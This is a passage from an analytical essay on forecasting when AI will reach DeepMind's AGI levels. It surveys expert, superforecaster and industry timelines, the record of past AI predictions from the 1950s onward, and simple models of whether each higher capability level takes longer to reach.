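Their forecast for software is harder to defend. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The best models can already complete tasks of at least three hours at that success rate, so eight hours is only 1.4 doublings away. That would take five months at the recent rate or ten at the old one, so models would reach eight hours some time in 2027. Either the experts expect progress to slow sharply very soon or they did not extrapolate the trend. If they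 were similarly cautious about other work, 2050 is too late even for Expert AGI.

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has given much earlier dates. Longterm Wiki reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, compared with a median of 50 years away in 2020. The 2027 and 2031 figures are only a rough guide, because they change as people revise their forecasts and Longterm Wiki doesn't date them. Metaculus's long-running AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exam and programming benchmarks, and assemble a model car. AI long ago met the standard of the exams, which is not far from Level 2. A Metaculus date could be too late for Competent AGI because assembling the car tests robotics, which the DeepMind levels exclude. It could also be too early because nothing in the question requires weeks of work on one project.

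### Forecasts that date more than one level

Testing the claim that each later level will take longer to reach requires dates for at least two levels from the same forecaster. Combining an optimist's date of 2028 for Level 2 with LEAP's date of 2050 for Level 3, for example, would suggest a wait of 22 years, but most of that gap would come from disagreement between the forecasters.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and co-author of "Levels of AGI", saw a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected "full AGI" three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg set out this scale, which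 continues to ASI, in a podcast interview introduced by Google DeepMind's *The arrival of AGI* (December 2025).

| Forecast | When made | Nearest DeepMind level | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | December 2025 | 2, or a little below | 2028 |
| Metaculus | undated | roughly 2, plus robotics | 2031 |
| Legg, full AGI | December 2025 | 4 or higher | 2031–2034 |
| AI Impacts, every task | October 2023 | above 2, possibly 5 | 2047 |
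| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 3, with extra conditions | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every job | October 2023 | above 2, possibly 5 | 2116 |

The two forecasts nearest to Level 2 are also the two earliest. Minimal AGI may be slightly easier than Competent AGI, because it has to match only what most people can do, not what people with a particular skill can do. In that case, Competent AGI would arrive between Legg's two dates, by 2034 at the latest, which is within ten years.

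Legg's dates contradict the claim that waits lengthen at the later levels. Morris and colleagues put the first Level 1 systems in 2023, so if minimal AGI is Level 2 and arrives in 2028, that step will have taken more than four years. For the waits to lengthen, the next two steps, to Expert and then Exceptional, would have to take more than eight years in total, but Legg allows three to six. The claim could survive if full AGI were only Level 3, because a single step of six years would be longer than the one before it. However, Level 3 is set at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and Legg's full AGI can produce new scientific theories and symphonies, which is beyond the 90th percentile of scientists and composers.

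Shah and colleagues' safety paper focuses on Exceptional AGI (Level 4) and comes close to giving a date for it. They "find it plausible" that developers will build "powerful AI systems" by 2030, but they attach no probability to this. A safety team also has good reason to prepare for an early date that it considers unlikely, because preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. Their argument is mostly about inputs. They found no technical barrier to training compute growing at its recent rate until 2030. They chose a five-year horizon partly because estimates further ahead are too uncertain.

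Suppose Exceptional AGI arrived by the end of 2030 and each level took longer to reach than the one before. By the same arithmetic as for Hassabis's latest estimate, Competent AGI would have to have arrived by early 2026, which is possible only on the looser reading of "most". But Shah and colleagues don't expect each level to take longer. They think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and set off accelerating progress. They assume that capabilities won't jump without a matching increase in compute and research effort, but they put no limit on how fast that increase could come.

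DeepMind's forecasts are not independent of one another. Legg co-wrote the safety paper, and he and Hassabis have run the company together since they founded it.

AI Impacts also asked the researchers it surveyed what would happen after machines could do every task. According to 80,000 Hours, they gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. How relevant this estimate is to the DeepMind levels again depends on who the "human workers" are. If machines have to beat only typical workers, an explosion would move them through the upper levels quickly. But if they have to beat the best workers, they would already be at the top of the scale before any explosion, so the estimate would not help predict the wait from Competent to Expert.

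### Who makes the forecasts

AI company leaders give the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the LEAP results, contrasts the panel with industry leaders who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Like Hassabis, these leaders have inside knowledge but also gain from being believed, since the prospect of AGI attracts investors and staff. The term "human-level AI" is also vague, so a leader's prediction could be right about one kind of system while investors imagine a different kind.

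Financial motives can't fully explain developers' forecasts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading labs were close to AI better than the best people on nearly every measure of intelligence, which would put it at Exceptional AGI or above. Firms that only wanted to impress investors would gain little from employees asking for ways to slow the research. By September there were enough such appeals for the broadcaster CNA to publish *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

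This shows that many insiders sincerely believe their forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are right. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and once there they work alongside others who agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers in general may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

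Some people with no stake in an AI company also give fairly early dates. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent academics, have each predicted human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, according to AISafety.info. It quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of current methods, as saying that AGI is "several years" away, and may not be decades away. The AI Futures Project, a research group outside the labs, makes a bolder forecast than most company leaders. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's entire human research staff.

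For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities such as Berkeley and Princeton in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth. The doubts were more about speed than possibility, since the researchers generally agreed that AI could come to improve itself. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

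Academics usually first use a new system when the public does, months after its developers, and that delay matters when capabilities double in a few months. LEAP has the same problem, since only 20 of its original 339 experts (about 6%) worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). But academics have less to gain from short timelines, and some study the weaknesses, such as those in memory and planning, that could hold AI back.

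Building AI and forecasting it are also different skills. 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher can publish papers on one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Superforecasters have a proven ability to weigh evidence but little technical knowledge of AI. In LEAP's latest survey, their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and their date for eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

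Todd found that over the past 18 months, company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic, while experts, and especially superforecasters, expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders and LEAP's experts published dates two decades apart, but they may disagree about Competent AGI by much less, because the experts were forecasting something closer to Expert AGI.

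## How earlier forecasts of AI fared

Todd found that forecasters have recently underestimated AI, though the field is known for overestimating it. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of AI research expected human-level machines within about twenty years and were wrong by decades. A forecast of Competent AGI within five to ten years resembles theirs. Whether to move that forecast later or earlier depends on what caused the errors in each period.

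### Forecasts of the 1950s to 1970s

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name, was more modest than many later forecasts. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues suggested that ten people study the subject for two months. They hoped for "a significant advance" on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves, and set no date for human-level AI. Their larger mistake was to think the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the computers of the day, though they accepted that those computers might be too slow to simulate much of the brain.

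Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found the same mistake in a 1961 discussion. Marvin Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

The table lists early forecasts that gave at least a rough date. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and codebreaker, and Herbert Simon was one of the first AI researchers.

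| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | 1967 |
| Good | 1959 | a "really useful artificial brain" in about 13 to 30 years | 1972–1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | machines will design better machines, causing an explosion in science | 1978 |
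| Minsky | 1967 | the problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s |
| Good | 1970 | a machine far beyond any human intellect by about 1994, give or take 10 years | 1984–2004 |

All of these forecasts failed. The narrowest, about chess, came true 30 years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The best-known forecast is Simon's from 1960, often dated to 1965, that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. This argument is weak, because people would keep a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest, even if machines were better at everything.

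The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

Many computer scientists were less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American researchers in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly chose more than 50 years.

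Some sceptics also had good reasons. Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, argued in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, in which no single component did a simple, describable job. Today's neural networks fit that description well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique in 1965 that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, but AI researchers hardly responded to it.

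The failures cost the field much of its funding. In 1966 a US government committee reported that it saw no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government stopped paying for research on it. In Britain, James Lighthill's critical report of 1973 led the government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time.

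Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then that boom collapsed too. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about these narrow products, so its end is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI. But the collapse shows that investment in AI can fall quickly when results disappoint, and the growth in compute that supports today's forecasts of near-term AGI also depends on investors' confidence.

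### Always twenty years away

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this claim on a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Many earlier forecasts put human-level AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) that they classed as non-expert. One explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but late enough that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.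 Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to forecast AI badly. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody can practise predicting the first human-level AI.

Two of the study's other conclusions turned out to be unsound. One was that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this came from misreading a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by each forecaster's actual field.

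| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differed considerably, though each group was small. People working on AGI itself gave the shortest forecasts, either because they knew more or because optimists choose that work.

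The other unsound conclusion concerned 15 predictions that had already failed. Their waiting times looked much like those in the whole database, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection bias. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it had put AI less than 22 years ahead. Failed predictions are therefore mostly those with short waiting times, regardless of the forecasters' skill.

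AI Impacts found that the earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six published predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the database's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But six predictions is a small sample, and the 1972 survey was no more optimistic than surveys from after 2005.

In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) noticed that the median forecast seemed to have moved back by about a year every year, as it would if forecasters always answered "about twenty years". Forecasts made that way would contain no information. Since 2020, however, the dates on Metaculus and in surveys of AI researchers have moved closer. Forecasters are now reacting to something, although it could be excitement as well as evidence.

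Muehlhauser also made his own forecast in 2016, which came due this year. He was confident that nobody would build "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years. He suggested defining it as a machine that matches the median-skilled worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. This definition includes physical jobs, but is otherwise very close to Level 2 with a strict reading of "most". He was right, though the physical jobs alone would have been enough to make his forecast correct.

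### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Since about 2022, forecasters have more often made the opposite error. The table shows Todd's scores for forecasts from the past 18 months and one result from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (2022) | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
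| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
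| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so typical forecasts were even further off. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding another two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while continuing to double gives 64%.

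The surveyed researchers' date of 2054 was the furthest off. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). In September the company announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and says that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

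The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 experts and superforecasters who answered questions about several technologies in the 2022 tournament. On the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

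Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends. That result only weakly supports using trends such as METR's, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on computer use. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems.

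These surprises count for less than their number suggests, because they have a common cause. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics or programming, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A forecaster in 2022 who failed to foresee reasoning models would have been wrong about nearly all of these benchmarks. The record is therefore strong evidence that people underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence that they underestimate it in areas such as lasting memory or dealing with clients.

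### How AI 2027 compares with events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding completely in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The timeline is aggressive, but the scenario includes enough numbers for readers to check its predictions.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75% as more data came in. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%.

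Accuracy varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Todd puts the revenue of the leading company, Anthropic, at around $65 billion a year by September 2026, far above the scenario's $38 billion.

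Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median of those predictions gives 84%. They published their spreadsheet, so others can check the grades.

The end of 2027 is about 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the point it places at the end of 2027 would come after 37 to 47 months, between May 2028 and March 2029. This assumes that compute keeps growing fast and that progress keeps the same relative pace, even though the scenario has AI speeding up its own development later on. Lifland and Kokotajlo started from the 65% pace, adjusted for slower growth in compute and staff, and put the whole step from automated coding to superintelligence at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

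AI progress has so far been somewhat slower than in a scenario that put superintelligence in 2027. Forecasts that put major advances decades away have been wrong by much more.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some recent forecasts, like Simon's, predicted progress too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that there is still a shortage.

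The headcount shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether he was wrong about AI's performance. A hospital can employ more radiologists even if AI reads scans better than they do, because radiologists also do other work and cheaper scans may increase demand. The DeepMind scale rates capability, not employment, so the part of Hinton's error that concerns jobs isn't evidence about when AI will reach a given level.

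The forecasts for self-driving cars also overestimated capability. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla didn't carry paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it started with a small fleet and an employee in each car. A car that drives well nearly all the time still needs supervision, because its rare mistakes can kill people.

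Musk also predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, along with a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of the five forecasts the site has settled came true. But the site is small and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its success rate is not a fair measure of AI forecasts in general.

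Whether Altman's forecast missed is also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that agents for everyday errands struggled to attract users in 2025, but Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. Todd found that things company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

### What the successful forecasts had in common

The only successful forecast on AI Forecast Ledger's list was the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk's forecast of AI "smarter than any human" also had a deadline, but it lacked the Olympiad's published passing score and problems with answers that judges could check.

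A precise test makes a forecast easier to grade, but the details of the test can move the date by years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that an AI solve the problem independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, the median forecast of its 17 participants was December 2035. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came three months later, but it may never count because mathematicians worked on it with the AI.

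Forecasters have erred in both directions on measures of AI progress other than benchmarks. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. More recently, though, forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue and how often people use AI at work.

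The forecasts that proved too early all required AI to replace a person completely. A company can pay for a coding agent that fails on a third of its tasks because a programmer will check the work, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes. Physical work adds another difficulty. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, compares researchers' forecasts with what happened. The researchers had expected AI to write code for simple sorting algorithms in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They had also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't when the magazine made the comparison.

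Competent AGI falls between these cases. The DeepMind scale excludes physical work and doesn't require anyone to use the system, which removes two causes of past over-optimism. But a system must match the median skilled adult on a whole task, including the parts a human assistant would otherwise correct.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". People can predict grind, the steady results of work and money, fairly well, but they are bad at predicting insight because they don't know what the missing idea is or how hard it will be to find. If Competent AGI needs a new way for AI to learn on the job, finding it would take insight, and forecasters who rely on trends could be as wrong as Simon was when he relied on early successes in chess and algebra.

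### Davidson's estimate from past efforts

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy asked in 2021 how likely AGI would seem to someone who ignored the state of AI. He imagined a person who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year, this person learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and that nobody had built AGI yet.

The simplest estimate uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, the rule puts its chance on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counted each year as an attempt. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

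Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years, however. It puts the chance of success in the very first year at 50%, and within the first ten years at 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance. If that chance is 1 in *k*, the chance after *n* failed years becomes

1 / (*k* + *n* − 0)

for the next year, and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is *m* / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1). With *k* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the result is 16/379, or about 4%, which matches his central figure at this stage.

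He chose the starting chance by comparing AGI with other developments. Serious scientific fields often achieve very ambitious goals within several decades, which supports at least a 5% chance in the first 50 years. But technologies that transform all work and society are rare, and the only good examples are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which supports a low figure.

He then raised the estimate to 8% because the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, compared with about 4% in a typical field. When he counted attempts by computing power instead, the estimate rose to 15%. After weighting these and other approaches, including some chance that AGI is impossible, he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

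The formula also shows how much past failures should lower the estimate. With *k* = 300, 64 years without AGI reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, a fall of less than a fifth. Someone who, before 1956, thought AGI was fairly likely should have lowered their estimate much more, but the failures don't prove that AGI is far away.

Davidson's estimate leaves out how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, and he warned that it was only a starting point. His definition of AGI is also stricter than Level 2, because it requires AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

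His end date is ten years from now. If the chance were the same every year, 8% over 16 years would leave about 5% for the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Raising 5% to even odds requires evidence about 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The progress since 2021 is strong evidence, but much of it could also have happened if AI were going to become superhuman at mathematics and then take another 15 years to learn a job as an employee does. For Competent AGI, the starting chance should be higher than 5% because the standard is lower, so weaker evidence would be enough to reach even odds.

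### How far to correct a five-to-ten-year forecast

Simon predicted a wait of 20 years, and it has already lasted 66. Good predicted 16 years, from 1962 to 1978, and that wait has already lasted 64. Both are more than three times as long as predicted. Stretching five to ten years by a factor of three or four gives 15 to 40 years. This correction assumes that today's forecasters are in the same position as Simon, but he had no measured trend to extend and was wrong about how much computing power the job needed.

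Company leaders' recent forecasts suggest a smaller correction. Things they expected in six months took up to three times as long. Multiplying Hassabis's latest estimate of two to three years by one to three gives a range of two to nine years. Todd's rule comes from forecasts of a few months, so nobody knows whether it works for longer ones.

A forecaster can also allow for the chance of repeating Simon's mistake without assuming it. Suppose present trends imply a 50% chance of Competent AGI by 2036, but there is a 25% chance that they are as misleading as the early successes were. If Davidson's 5% applies in that case, the overall chance is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 39%. If the chance that the trends are misleading is 50% instead, the overall chance is about 28%.

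Whether past errors suggest that Competent AGI will arrive sooner or later than forecast depends on what "most cognitive tasks" means. If it means more than half, and people can check the answers to many of those tasks, recent underestimates of AI progress are a reason to expect it sooner. If it means nine in ten, including work that depends on lasting memory and on other people, the overly early forecasts for self-driving cars are a better guide, and the later end of the forecast should extend well beyond ten years.

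The record also bears on the claim that each later level will take longer to reach. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and the surveyed researchers didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem until the 2050s. But AI went from Olympiad gold to the Navier–Stokes solution in 14 months. At least in mathematics, the people who expected the highest levels to come slowly were the furthest off.

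## Whether each higher level is harder to reach

The usual reason for expecting long waits between the higher levels is that the work gets more complex. That would apply to AI in general, though mathematics may be an exception. The argument has three premises: higher levels require harder skills, harder skills take more resources to develop, and the resources needed grow faster than the resources developers have. These resources include computing power, data, researchers and money.

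A rising cost alone doesn't lengthen the waits, because developers' means have been multiplying too. If effective compute stands for those means and grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait between two levels is

wait in years = ln(cost of the higher level ÷ cost of the lower level) ÷ ln *g*

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year and each of two steps requires a 100-fold increase in it, each step takes 1.9 years. If the second step required a 1,000-fold increase instead, it would take 2.8 years.

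Growth in compute will probably slow around 2030, while AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress. Neither effect depends on how hard the levels are to reach. Difficulty itself would lengthen the waits only if each step multiplied the resources needed by more than the previous step did.

### The distance between the levels

The percentiles that define the levels show roughly how far apart the levels are. Suppose skill at a task follows a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with most people near the middle and very few at either end. Statisticians measure distance along this curve in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. In the table, the best of a million people stands in for "outperforms all humans".

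| Level | Position among skilled adults | Standard deviations above the median | Step from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | 50th percentile | 0 | – |
| Expert AGI | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| ASI | best of a million | 4.75 | 2.4 |

If AI improved at a steady pace and took two years to get from Competent to Expert, it would need about 1.6 more years to reach Exceptional and then 3.8 to reach ASI. The wait for Exceptional AGI would be shorter than the wait for Expert AGI, which contradicts the claim that every wait gets longer. But if the pace fell by more than about 18% after Expert AGI, the wait for Exceptional AGI would be longer.

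The length of the last step depends on how many people have the skill. If only a thousand people have it, the best of them is about 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the last step shrinks to 0.76 standard deviations and becomes the shortest of the three. The calculation gives no length for the step from Emerging to Competent AGI, because the DeepMind scale defines Emerging (Level 1) by comparison with unskilled people, and the distribution includes only skilled adults.

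The bell curve is a doubtful assumption. Psychologists scale IQ scores to fit one, but in research or business a few people produce far more than everyone else. Suppose the median person produces 1 unit and output rises by a factor of 2.72 with each standard deviation of skill. The person at the 90th percentile then produces 3.6 units, the person at the 99th produces 10, and the best of a million produces 116. If an AI's output grew by a fixed amount each year, each step would take longer than the last, but if it grew by a fixed percentage, the times would keep the earlier proportions of 1.28 to 1.05 to 2.4. METR's time horizons have grown in the second way, so the calculation isn't obviously wrong for AI, but nobody has measured output like this across most cognitive tasks.

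*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, provides a rough check. The lab used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to add groups of people to the scale as if they were AI models, based on their published scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. On the lab's trend line, AI reached the first three groups in December 2022, February 2024 and May 2025, and is projected to reach the top performers around October 2027. The first two waits are similar, at 14 and 15 months, and the third is much longer, at 29 months, which is the same pattern as in the percentile calculation.

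The lab's groups don't match the DeepMind levels, and most have only two to four human scores. The group of top performers has two, one from the best player on a test of recognising places and one from a triple Olympiad gold medallist on a set of mathematics problems. The evidence for the steady pace is stronger. *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* found that nearly all the trends on the dimensions it could observe were straight lines, with no sign that progress had sped up or slowed down.

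### Waiting for the slowest ability

A general system reaches a level only when enough of its abilities have reached it. If "most" tasks means nearly all of them, the date depends on the slowest of the required abilities. The next table shows how many years a hypothetical system takes to reach each level on two abilities, both of which it needs. Ability A starts one standard deviation below the median and gains one standard deviation a year. Ability B starts at the median but gains only 0.4 a year.

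| | Competent | Expert | Exceptional | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Ability B | 0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| Both | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 11.9 |

The waits between levels are now 2.2, 2.6 and 6.1 years. Each is longer than the one before, although neither ability's improvement slows down. Ability A determines when the system becomes Competent, and the slower ability B determines every later date. When abilities improve at steady but unequal speeds, the time needed per standard deviation can rise from one level to the next but can't fall. This is a stronger reason to expect longer waits than the complexity argument, because it applies even if no skill gets harder to improve.

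A missing ability can instead make the wait for Competent AGI long and the waits for the next two levels very short. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on everything except lasting memory, where it has been stuck at the 5th for years. If a new method raised its memory to the 99th percentile within twelve months, the system would reach Competent, Expert and Exceptional AGI in the same year.

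For present systems, each higher level may or may not be harder to reach. The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), splits ability into four kinds, three of which have enough recent data to forecast. By the end of August 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group on scientific knowledge, though those tests mostly measure recall. On agentic work (carrying out long tasks), they were about level with skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence (solving abstract puzzles), they were still behind domain experts, but if the trend held, they would catch the experts by spring 2027 and the top performers by mid-2028.

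If fluid intelligence were the slowest ability, AI would go from expert to top performer in little more than a year. But these dates are uncertain, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by months or years. A few weeks later, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect result on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the gap in fluid intelligence may close sooner.

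Unlike the slowest-ability rule, the model also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation didn't converge. Lasting memory, the ability most likely to be missing, isn't one of the four kinds.

### From beginner to champion

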